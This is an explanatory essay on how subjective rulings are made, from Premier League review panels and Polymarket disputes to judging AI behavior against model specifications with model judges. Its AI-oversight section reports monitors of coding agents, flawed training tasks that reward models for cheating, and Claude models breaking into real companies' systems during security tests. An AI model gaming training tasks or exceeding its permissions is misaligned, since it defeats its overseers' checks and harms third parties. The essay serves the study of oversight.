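# Human arbiters of subjective outcomes as a template for judging AI behavior

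## What a subjective ruling is, and where AI oversight depends on them

A subjective ruling is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, on a question that no measurement can settle. Referees make such rulings when they call a foul, juries when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and content moderators when they decide whether a post is hateful. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, need them whenever a bet depends on the meaning of a word like "permanent". AI developers need them too, because much of what they want from a model, such as honesty or care, can't be measured. The arbiter is whoever has the authority to make the ruling, which may be a person, a panel or an AI model.

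In an English football match in August 2026, Liverpool's goalkeeper, Alisson, made contact with Williams of Nottingham Forest while trying to save the ball, and the referee gave a penalty. The Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Match Round 2 decisions* (2026) reports that a panel of five later voted three to two that it was not a foul. (KMI stands for "key match incident".) The majority held that Alisson's momentum made the contact inevitable and that it fell below the threshold for a penalty. Yet all five agreed that the video assistant referee, an official who watches replays and can ask the referee to look again, was right not to intervene, because the penalty was not a clear and obvious error.

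The panel split even though all its members had enough information. Three are former players or coaches, one comes from the league and one from the refereeing body. The Premier League explains that all of them train in the laws of the game, receive the same video clips, watch them together and discuss them before voting.

Such splits are less common than television punditry would suggest. Adding the votes in the Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Panel Matchweek 1* (2026) gives 56 on-field decisions over two rounds, and the panel divided on six of them, four about physical contact and two about handball. All twelve votes on whether a goal was offside were unanimous. But so were 38 of the other 44, most of which concerned fouls and handballs. A question can be subjective in kind and still have an answer that nearly everyone gives. (The panelists talk before they vote, so the figures probably overstate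 how often five people would agree if each judged alone.)

### Three sources of dispute

People who contest a ruling may disagree about the facts, about what the criteria mean, or, if they agree on both, about how to apply the criteria to the facts.

Better evidence can settle some disputes about facts. When Aston Villa played Arsenal, the referee gave a penalty for a foul on Saka, but the replay showed that the foul had happened just outside the penalty area, and all five panelists accepted the change to a free kick. Other facts, such as a player's intent, are not visible on video. When the ball struck the arm of Manchester United's Maguire in another match, the footage showed where his arm went, but the panelists had to infer why, and one of the five thought the handball was deliberate.

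Unclear criteria cause a different kind of dispute, in which people agree on what happened but disagree about what the criteria mean. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI model told to "minimize harm". The model might count only physical harm, or it might include emotional and reputational harm, and it might switch unpredictably between the two readings.

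The disagreement over Alisson's penalty is an example of differing judgment. The panelists had the same clips and the same laws, but they weighed the contact differently. One could instead blame unclear criteria, with some justification, since nobody has written down how much contact is too much. But any wording that referees could apply at speed would depend on another word of degree, such as "considerable" or "excessive", and the argument would then be about that word. A workable test is that a dispute comes from differing judgment if neither a fuller record nor a clearer text would end it.

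The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cameras and logs help establish facts, and redrafting helps clarify criteria. When the problem is one of judgment, an institution can only choose carefully who decides and how others may check the decision.

### Rules and standards

Whoever writes the criteria decides how much judgment to leave to the arbiter. A rule's content is settled in advance, while a standard leaves some content for the arbiter to supply. Football's offside margin works as a rule. According to the Premier League, officials have used thicker lines to check offsides since the 2021/22 season, to give attackers the benefit of the doubt. In September's published decisions, a Newcastle player's margin fell within those lines and the goal stood. "Reckless" is a standard, because the referee knows what to look for but has to judge how much of it is enough.

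The same physical event can fall under a rule or a standard, depending on the drafting. The Premier League treats handball by a goal scorer as a factual matter, which the referee need not review on the pitchside monitor. Maguire had not scored the goal, so the panel had to decide whether the contact was accidental, and it split 4–1 on that question. Rules can also contain standards. One offside decision in the Liverpool match depended partly on whether a defender's touch counted as a "controlled action", which cannot be determined by drawing a line on a screen.

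Neither rules nor standards are better in general. He and colleagues describe the trade-off lawmakers face between clear, rigid rules, which adapt badly to new situations, and broad standards, which adapt well but invite inconsistent readings. They add that a standard's value depends on the surrounding institutions that can catch a misreading, which bears directly on AI. For example, an instruction to "be reasonable" is safer in a system with courts of appeal than in one without.

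### The steps that different institutions share

Markets, platforms, courts and sports have settled on much the same sequence for reaching a final answer about a disputed event, though few use every step.

1. Criteria: someone writes down, before the case arises, what the ruling will turn on.
2. Arbiters: the institution chooses who decides, and tries to pick people with no stake in the answer.
3. Record: the parties or the institution gather what the arbiter will see, such as video, logs and arguments.
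4. First ruling: the arbiter decides, and the decision stands unless something disturbs it.
5. Objection: those entitled to contest the ruling have a limited time to do so, sometimes at the price of a deposit.
6. Appeal: another arbiter reviews the contested ruling and decides how much weight to give the first one.
7. Enforcement: the market pays out, the post comes down, or the player takes the penalty.
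8. Audit: someone checks rulings afterward, including those that nobody contested, to learn how often arbiters go wrong.

In Alisson's case, the laws of the game were the criteria and the referee made the first ruling. The video assistant checked it without waiting for a complaint, since players have no formal right to lodge one. The last step was an audit by the panel of five, whose 3–2 vote did not change the match score.

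### Where AI oversight makes such rulings

Oversight of AI involves the same kind of decision almost by definition. Gaube, Langer and colleagues define human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for it. They count normative judgments about justice and fairness among the overseer's tasks. AI developers and outside evaluators make these rulings at four points.

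The largest number of these rulings come during training. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. People and AI models rate a system's outputs against a list of specifications, typically written by the developer, and training then pushes the system toward outputs that rate well. Anthropic introduced a version called Constitutional AI, in which a model does most of the rating. According to He and colleagues, the system first drafts a response to a harmful request, a copy of the model criticizes the draft against a randomly chosen principle, and the system revises it. Later, a model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and those picks become the training signal. People write the principles but do not see most of the individual rulings.

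People do rule on the training tasks themselves, which can be flawed in ways that reward a model for cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flag suspect tasks and human reviewers who rule on the flags. Reviewers sometimes dismissed flags as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags. Giving a human the last word therefore doesn't guarantee a better ruling, especially when flags arrive faster than people can handle them, as they did at Anthropic in spring 2026.

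Safety tests are a second setting that depends on subjective rulings. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Whether it retrieved the information is a matter of fact, but scoring whether it behaved recklessly along the way takes judgment. Anthropic now tests specifically for recklessness, the same word the football panel uses for a bad tackle. A model judge usually scores this kind of conduct, because developers run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times and no staff could read every transcript. People write the scoring instructions and read a sample of the transcripts.

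Oversight also depends on subjective rulings for AI agents already in use, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking read the sessions of the company's own coding agents after they ended, look for behavior at odds with the user's intent or company rules, and pass suspicious cases to people. AINews reported that in about five months the model reviewed tens of millions of sessions and sent roughly 1,000 conversations, at most about one in ten thousand, to human reviewers. Many of those conversations came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. A person has the final say on the sessions the model flags, but the model in effect decides the rest by not flagging them.

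People usually take the lead only after a serious incident, and even then a model may do much of the searching. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the episode "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). Staff reversed that view in September after closer study. Anthropic rated how worrying each model's conduct was, and calls these ratings a "subjective assessment".

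### Measuring whether judges agree

If a model is to rule in place of a person, someone has to check how often the two would rule alike, and a raw percentage flatters them. Two judges who both pass most cases will agree often even if neither pays any attention. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each pass 60% of cases and fail 40%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would pass a case 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both would fail it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so they would agree on 52% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5, which is halfway between chance agreement, where kappa is 0, and perfect agreement, where kappa is 1.

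The correction for chance agreement matters most when violations are rare, as they normally are in monitoring. If each judge passes 95% of sessions, chance agreement rises to 90.5%. Two judges who agree on 95% of sessions then have a kappa of only about 0.47, slightly worse than the pair who agreed on 76%.

An important limitation of kappa is that it measures agreement, and judges can agree on a mistake. Two copies of one model might score close to 1 while misreading the criteria in the same way. Kappa also tells us little unless the judges decide separately, so it would not suit the football panel's votes, which are cast after a discussion.

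### The claim to be tested

He and colleagues argue that legal texts are ambiguous too, and that human judges also read them differently, but that legal systems constrain those readings with safeguards such as transparent appellate review, the duty to follow earlier rulings, and accepted methods of interpretation. Alignment pipelines, the steps developers use to train a model to follow their principles, "offer no comparable protections". This matters in practice because model judges often disagree. On 20 of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles, at least one of five model judges dissented in more than half the cases tried.

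Their main target is Constitutional AI, and the charge fits best there, where a model's reading of a principle is used directly in training. It fits the later stages less well. By 2026 OpenAI had people reviewing what its monitor flagged, and Anthropic had revised its own first ruling on a serious incident and signed an agreement for METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate independently. These checks may not be comparable to an appeal. A court of appeal gives reasons that bind later judges, and a losing party with a right of appeal can insist on being heard, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

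The other half of the claim assumes that legal safeguards constrain judges, but how well they do so depends on their design. An appeal reaches only the rulings that somebody contests, and a reviewer who defers heavily to the first arbiter will let many errors stand. Similarly, five panelists endorsed leaving a penalty in place even though three of them thought it was wrong.

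## Writing the criteria before the case arises

Prediction markets have a strong reason to write careful criteria, because the wording can determine who wins a bet. On Polymarket, one of the largest, traders buy "Yes" or "No" shares in a question about the future. Each winning share eventually pays $1, and losing shares pay nothing. Polymarket's *Resolution* lists what the company fixes before trading starts: the source that will determine the outcome, the date from which the market can settle, and the treatment of edge cases. Payouts depend on these rules rather than on the market's title, which only describes the question.

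Events sometimes expose a gap in those rules after trading has begun. Polymarket may then publish a note headed "Additional context", which cannot change the fundamental intent of the question. If traders dispute the result, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and Polymarket expects them to consider the note. The limit on notes is sensible because traders chose their positions under the original rules. But it only works if people can tell a clarification from a change, and they disagreed about that in June 2026.

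Small differences in wording can decide a result. The law firm Steptoe gives the example of the 2026 Super Bowl, where the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi had both taken bets on whether she would "perform". Polymarket paid out on "Yes". Kalshi's more precise rules excluded dancing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, so the result depended on whether she had sung, which Kalshi could not establish. It froze trading and paid both sides at the last market price, 26 cents for "Yes" and 74 cents for "No".

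### The "permanent" peace deal

In 2026, Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. Trading on the series had passed $345 million by June 15, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026).

The drafters had been careful. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, reproduces the rules of the June 7 contract. A qualifying agreement had to indicate explicitly that military hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or use equivalent language. The drafters excluded explicitly temporary agreements and gave the example of an extension of the two-week ceasefire announced on April 7. The two countries could establish an agreement by signing or formally adopting a written text, or both governments could clearly confirm in public that a qualifying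 agreement had been "definitively established".

Then the two governments reached a memorandum of understanding, announced on June 14, that seemed to fit both the definition and the exclusion. In it they declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" and committed to reaching a final agreement within 60 days, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*. Traders holding "Yes" relied on the word "permanent", while those holding "No" argued that the 60-day term for a final agreement made the memorandum an interim deal.

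They also disagreed about timing. Donald Trump wrote on June 14 that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the countries had finalized a memorandum, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The formal signing came on June 17, two days after the deadline of a contract that drew $177 million in trading. That day Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

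Trading continued throughout the dispute. Chepkova (2026) points out in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* that people could now bet on how the arbiters would read the contract. The arbiters chose "Yes", which had more than 99% of the voting power while the vote was open. Trading across all the dates eventually reached $479 million, and a group of losing traders threatened to sue. In its report on their complaint, Ynetnews noted that the two sides were still attacking each other.

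The drafters had defined "permanent", the word most commentary blamed, by the language of the agreement rather than by whether the peace would last, so the later attacks don't show that the ruling was wrong. The phrase "explicitly temporary" was weaker, because the drafters had considered a plain ceasefire extension but not an agreement that ended hostilities permanently and left the final terms for later. "Definitively established" was also weak, because it left open whether two governments could meet that standard by announcing a deal they had yet to sign. "Yes" was a defensible reading on permanence. The timing was harder to judge. The rules allowed public confirmation in place of a signature, but one losing trader quoted by Ynetnews argued that Washington never officially confirmed the deal and that Tehran had backtracked before the deadline.

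Polymarket soon listed a more precise contract on whether the two countries would physically sign the deal by June 30. The rules, which Struct also reproduces, exclude electronic signatures and require authorized representatives of both countries to sign the same document or equivalent ones. An arbiter could apply these rules with little trouble. But this is a different question, and someone who wanted to know whether the war was over would learn less from the answer.

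### The sale that came to light a day late

Polymarket offered contracts on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company known for accumulating bitcoin, would sell any. As the financial firm Galaxy (2026) summarizes the rule, a contract resolved "Yes" if Strategy sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the contract's title. The rule has no word like "permanent" and looks about as clear as a rule can be.

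Strategy disclosed in a June 1 securities filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), traders twice challenged a proposed "No" on Polymarket's May 31 contract on a Strategy bitcoin sale, which sent the question to a vote. Polymarket then told the voters that no source had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that later confirmation "does not qualify". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that 98.6% of voting power backed "No". The contracts for June 30 and December 31 had already settled "Yes" without a dispute.

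Both sides accepted that the sale had happened in May, but the word "by" left room for dispute. In the rule as written, the deadline applied to the sale, whereas Polymarket's note applied it to the proof. Polymarket's position has some merit, because a market has to close at some point, and traders might wait months for their money if any later disclosure could count. But that is a reason to set a deadline for evidence in advance. Adding one after the filing was public looks more like changing the question than clarifying it, because voters had to decide whether anyone could have known about the sale, when traders had bet on whether Strategy would sell.

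Adding a sentence such as "A sale counts if Strategy made it by May 31 and disclosed it by June 14" to the rules would probably have prevented the dispute. Criteria for AI conduct also need a rule for evidence that surfaces later. Suppose an evaluator reports that an agent stayed within its permissions during a test, and a week later an engineer finds logs showing that it did not. The criteria should already specify whether such logs are grounds for reopening the ruling.

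### Choosing between rules and standards

The Iran contract left some content for the arbiter to supply. The Strategy contract set a bright-line rule but omitted a term. Both went wrong, so preferring one form over the other won't solve the problem, and it helps to consider the drawbacks of each.

The classic treatment is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard. Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their content is decided, which is before people act for a rule and afterward for a standard. A rule takes more effort to write because someone has to study the subject and decide the answer in advance, while a standard takes more effort to use, both for people working out what they may do and for arbiters judging what they did. Rules are therefore the better choice when similar cases come up often, and standards when cases are rare or too varied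 for one answer to fit.

Suppose a rule takes 200 hours to draft and a standard takes 20, but each ruling under the standard takes half an hour longer. The rule makes up for its extra 180 hours of drafting after 360 cases. If only ten cases arise, those extra hours of drafting save just five hours of ruling.

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behavior or prevent arbitrary enforcement. But broad language is adaptable, and He and colleagues mention that it also has a political advantage. Legislators who disagree can all vote for an ambiguous text, because each can hope that their own reading will prevail. Developers who collect principles from the public, or from several teams, may well be tempted to write ambiguous ones for the same reason.

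A model judge may apply one text millions of times, which would favor a detailed rule if the cases were alike. But the conversations and tasks it judges vary enormously, so such a rule may fit only a few of them. Each ruling by a model is also cheap, which removes much of the saving that justified the rule. The remaining reason to prefer a rule is predictability, because a developer who trains a model on a standard has only a rough idea of what the judge will reward.

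Developers have generally used both. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction that refusals should typically be a single sentence. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the specifications published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using models as judges, and found this instruction easy to evaluate. In one case, all three judges agreed that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had broken it and that GPT-4.1 had followed it. Other parts of the Model Spec, such as the principle that a model should "assume an objective point of view", leave the judge far more to decide.

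On October 29, 2026, OpenAI shifted its Model Spec toward standards. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it organized the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style but kept some firm boundaries. OpenAI argues that instructions cannot cover every case, and that more capable models need judgment for the rest.

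In Kaplow's terms, OpenAI is betting that a capable model can give a standard its content well and with little effort when it acts. That may be right. The bet makes it more important to know whether different judges will give a standard the same content, but the published tests of the Model Spec discussed below all used versions from before the change.

### Using disagreement to find weak passages

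A drafter can look for weak passages by giving the same case to several judges and seeing where they disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this on a large scale. They started from a list of 3,307 values, drew pairs at random, and had models write user requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with serving the business well.

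The researchers then gave three model judges the full OpenAI specification, a request, and an OpenAI model's response. Each judge decided whether the response was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted both non-compliant and ambiguous verdicts as flags. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3, an OpenAI model, 35.5%.

Pairs of judges applying a text that OpenAI wrote for its models to follow agreed on about 72% of responses on average. The average flag rate was 40%, so chance would produce agreement on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.42, the figure that Zhang and colleagues report, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

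Claude's greater strictness explains only part of its disagreement with o3. Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more responses than o3 did. If it were simply stricter, the two would have disagreed on only those 12.6%, but they disagreed on 32.5%. This implies that o3 was the stricter judge in about one case in ten, flagging a response that Claude had passed.

The judges' explanations help show why. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 found this compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved the refusal, citing a passage about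 behaving like a conscientious employee who can push back. Claude judged the refusal wrong, citing an exception that lets users transform material they supply.

In each case, the judges had the same request, response and specification, so a difference in evidence can't explain the split. Either one of them slipped, or they set different thresholds, or the text allowed both answers. Zhang and colleagues checked and found that most of the splits came from different readings of the principles, not from oversight. And because judges cite the passages they rely on, a drafter can trace a split to particular sentences. After the Holocaust case, for example, the drafter knows to state whether the passage on pushing back or the exception for users' own material takes priority. (Some splits will survive any redrafting, as with the football panel's disagreement over Alisson's penalty.)

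Models' answers can also expose a fault in the specification. All five OpenAI models broke the specification in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of scenarios where their answers differed widely. If five models try different approaches and all fail, there may be no approach that could pass. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts between the instruction to "assume best intentions" and the safety restrictions, where a model given a risky request would break one principle by helping and the other by refusing.

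Unanimous approval can also hide a gap in the specification. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others offered nothing. The judges passed every response because the specification gave no basis for preferring the helpful refusals.

### Finding contradictions in the text itself

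*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) objects that models' behavior is only indirect evidence about a specification. Models may differ because of their training or ability, and nobody outside the company knows which version of the text shaped which model. A contradiction can also go unnoticed if every model happens to resolve it the same way. The paper's alternative, VeriSpec, searches the specification directly for contradictions.

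The researchers first split the Model Spec of August 18, 2026 into 405 rules and recorded each rule's level of authority, the situation in which it applies, and the behavior it requires. Under the Model Spec, higher-level rules override lower-level ones, so only a conflict between rules at the same level is a true contradiction. Checking every pair would have required more than 80,000 comparisons, so they grouped related rules into 32 clusters and had Claude Opus 5 examine each cluster five times.

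To report a contradiction, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that no response could satisfy both, even given the exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions about them.

In one of the five cases, a developer asks the model to translate the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", and software will read the translation. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, but another requires it to point out false premises. In another case, a parent describes putting a child at risk and then asks the model to say "I'm not a bad mom". One rule permits polite reassurance, but another forbids flattery.

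The burden of proof screened out many false contradictions. With the same clusters but no such requirement, the model reported 221 contradictions, and the reviewers confirmed three. When the researchers gave a model the whole document and asked for contradictions, it reported 16, none of them real. Often the two passages it flagged were in tension, but it had missed a nearby exception that resolved the tension. Drafters who ask a chatbot to check their criteria are likely to get similar false reports.

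Five confirmed contradictions among 405 rules is not many, but nobody knows how many the method missed. The method also checks only for pairs of rules that cannot both be satisfied. It would miss a single phrase that two judges read differently, such as "factual accuracy" in the homeschool case, so a drafter also needs the disagreement test.

### Measuring ambiguity and reducing it

He and colleagues measured disagreement between readers so that a drafter can try to reduce it. They assumed that two reasonable readers, like judges, may use different methods of interpretation, so they wrote 12 interpretive strategies modeled on legal ones. The strategy called Narrow follows the literal text, the one called Broad follows the text's purpose, and the other ten come from more specific conventions that courts use. A model judges the same case once under each strategy, standing in for 12 readers.

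They measured the readers' disagreement by its entropy. If p is the share of readers who find a response compliant and q the share who do not, then

entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Suppose the 12 readers split 6–6. Each share is 0.5, and log₂ 0.5 is −1, so each side contributes 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. If they split 11–1, the shares are 0.917 and 0.083, which contribute 0.115 and 0.299, for a total of about 0.41 bits. If all 12 agree, the entropy is 0. A single dissenter produces about two-fifths of the maximum, so the measure is quite sensitive to small minorities.

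The team tried two ways to reduce entropy. One was to leave the rules unchanged and tell the judges how to interpret them. The judges were the same five open models, from three developers, that had often disagreed over the 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles, and they ruled on real chatbot conversations. Without guidance on interpretation, at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of the conversations on the two worst rules. One of these rules required responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to a request for help with a spreadsheet, for example.

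The researchers then took the five most contested rules and had all the judges follow the same strategy, trying each of the 12 over 5,000 conversations. Judges without guidance had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on every rule. Many strategies helped with the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. Choosing a strategy is also a substantive decision, because Narrow and Broad sometimes led to opposite rulings on the same response. Without guidance, all five models leaned toward Broad.

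The other approach was to rewrite the rules. A single model played all 12 readers, and the researchers chose the five rules that divided those readers most. In the simpler of two versions, a second model saw three hard cases and proposed ten new wordings. The researchers kept the wording with the lowest average entropy on a set of difficult conversations and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the gain fell below 0.01. The other version used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for agreement among the readers and for staying close to the original text.

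The table gives the best revisions, with their average entropy over 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the drafting.

| Original requirement (shortened) | Revised requirement (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
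| Respect freedom of thought, opinion and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The drop for "minimize overall threats to humanity" is roughly what would happen if a lone dissenter went from objecting in every conversation to objecting in one out of twelve.

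Three of the five revisions replaced a duty to do something with a duty not to do something, which probably explains much of their success. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a cake recipe "discourages" torture, but the recipe plainly doesn't promote it. The new rule also requires less, since a neutral answer about the history of slavery would satisfy it but might not have satisfied the original. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each of these revisions a majority saw no substantial shift in meaning. Even so, a drafter who cares about the duty to oppose cruelty might think too much was lost.

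### When judges agree on the wrong reading

Entropy shares kappa's limitation, since it measures only agreement. A rule scores a perfect 0 whether every reader finds it satisfied in every case or every reader finds it broken in every case. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a reading that matches the rulemaker's intent. Using one model for all 12 readers adds to the problem, since they share its blind spots.

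Ahmed and colleagues found a clear example in the Model Spec's guidance on imminent harm. OpenAI wanted its models to try to prevent real-world harm in dangerous situations, but the same passage required them to acknowledge their lack of training and give only generic advice. When a user needed to know how to perform CPR, the models under test explained how, and the judges marked them all non-compliant. The judges had followed the wording closely and agreed with one another, but their ruling would have penalized a model for helping to save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the judges, for reading the passage too narrowly, and the passage's wording.

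Tests for disagreement would miss this defect. To find it, someone has to decide the right answer before the judges rule and then compare their rulings with it. Similar caution applies to the Polymarket votes, which were nearly unanimous on contracts that had bitterly divided traders. UMA rewards voters for siding with the majority, so their agreement is weak evidence that the wording was clear.

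### A drafting procedure

These findings suggest a way to prepare criteria, whether for a market or for an AI agent.

1. Write. Define the terms that will decide the outcome, state the purpose they serve, and name the evidence that counts. Set one deadline for the event and another for the evidence. Where two requirements could collide, state which prevails.
2. Test on hard cases. Steptoe advises market operators to try their contracts on edge cases before trading opens, and the best ones nearly qualify, as the Iran memorandum did. The drafters should record the answer they want for each case, then have several judges rule separately. A split among the judges suggests an unclear passage. If the judges agree on an answer that the drafters didn't want, the wording is probably at odds with its purpose.
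3. Revise. Change the passages that caused trouble and test again on cases that played no part in the revision. People who did not write the new wording should check that it still asks for the same thing.
4. Freeze. Publish a dated version before the first real case, and judge conduct by the version in force when it took place.
5. Date later clarifications. Publish each one with its reason and apply it only to conduct after that date. A case already under way should go forward on the original text. If an evaluator has seen an agent's transcript and only then realizes that "unauthorized access" needs a narrower definition, the honest course is to report the result under both definitions.

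The procedure takes time, and Kaplow's reasoning applies here too, since criteria that will be used more often justify more testing. A company that will apply the same criteria to millions of transcripts has good reason to run several rounds. For a single investigation, it may be enough to try the draft on a dozen cases and leave the rest to a well-chosen arbiter.

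## Choosing arbiters and keeping them independent

Even with carefully drafted criteria, hard cases depend on who makes the ruling. An arbiter should understand the subject and have nothing to gain from either answer. These requirements often conflict, because the people who know most about a market or an AI model tend to have money or a career at stake.

### Five kinds of arbiter

An organization can let its own staff decide. They know the record and can rule quickly, and outsiders know whom to blame. Kalshi, an exchange registered with the US derivatives regulator, settles disputes in-house. The investor Nic Carter, whom Chepkova (2026) quotes in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, thinks Polymarket should do the same. But staff answer to their employer, and a company has a large stake in rulings on its own product, even if an exchange may have little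 stake in which of its customers wins a bet.

Appointed experts bring knowledge from outside the organization, but they often work in the same trade. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall gives the example of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred, and critics have complained of opacity, possible conflicts of interest and inconsistent outcomes.

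A random jury is hard to rig, since nobody knows whom to bribe until the draw. But jurors may know nothing about the subject, and a different draw might produce a different answer. Figure skating had the latter problem after 2002, when it began discarding some judges' marks at random. With 12 judges and three discarded, there are 220 possible panels. In the pairs event at the 2006 World Championships, the silver and bronze medalists would have swapped places without the random discards (Zitzewitz 2012, *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*).

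Voters with a stake in the outcome follow the subject closely and turn up to vote, unlike most people, but they may vote for whichever answer pays them.

A model judge costs little to run and has no bets on the outcome, but it can repeat the same misreading thousands of times. The company that trained it or the person who wrote its prompt may also have a stake.

### Voters with money on the answer

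Polymarket handed its disputes to UMA's token holders in 2022. Chepkova explains that outsourcing the rulings strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralized offshore system, outside the US regulator's reach. Votes are weighted by how many tokens each voter holds, and most voters are anonymous.

For *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), The Wall Street Journal investigated UMA voters by comparing blockchain records with Polymarket data. According to Chepkova's summary, at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. *Strange Judges*, a newsletter article on the same analysis, puts the number of such disputes at more than 300. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

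The 60% figure is the least worrying of these, since a voter can have an account without betting on the question at hand. The one-in-five figure is more serious, and probably too low, because anonymous voters can bet from wallets that nobody has linked to them. A single voter with a small bet may not affect the result, but when ten wallets hold most of the votes, a few large holders with a stake in the outcome can decide a case.

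Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to a summary on Webull. That is reassuring about the platform as a whole, where most questions have obvious answers, but it is little evidence of how well the arbiters decide the cases that require judgment, where large sums may be at stake. One contract, on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit, attracted more than $200 million in bets. Hall recounts that it first resolved "Yes" after several news outlets had described his outfit as a suit, and that UMA's token holders then disputed the result and reversed it.

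One voter, known as "Scout", admitted to regularly voting on contracts in which he held a position. He argued that the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest is "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point that knowledge matters, but a trader who understands a contract can explain it to the voters without voting himself, as expert witnesses do in court.

### Paying voters to agree

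UMA also fines voters who side with the minority. The idea is that if all voters expect the others to report the truth, the truth is the safest vote. But the fine depends on the majority's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Let q be the chance, in a voter's estimation, that the majority will vote "Yes". Let r be the reward for siding with the majority and s the penalty for missing it. Then

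expected gain from voting "Yes" = q × r − (1 − q) × s

expected gain from voting "No" = (1 − q) × r − q × s

Voting "Yes" pays better whenever q is above one half. The voter's own opinion about the right answer appears in neither formula.

Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the right answer is "Yes" but sees a 70% chance that the largest token holders will swing the vote to "No". If voters gain $100 for matching the final result and lose $100 otherwise, voting honestly loses $40 on average, while voting "No" gains $40. This incentive does no harm on easy questions, because a voter who finds the evidence overwhelming will assume that others do too, but on hard questions the voter has to guess what the largest holders will do.

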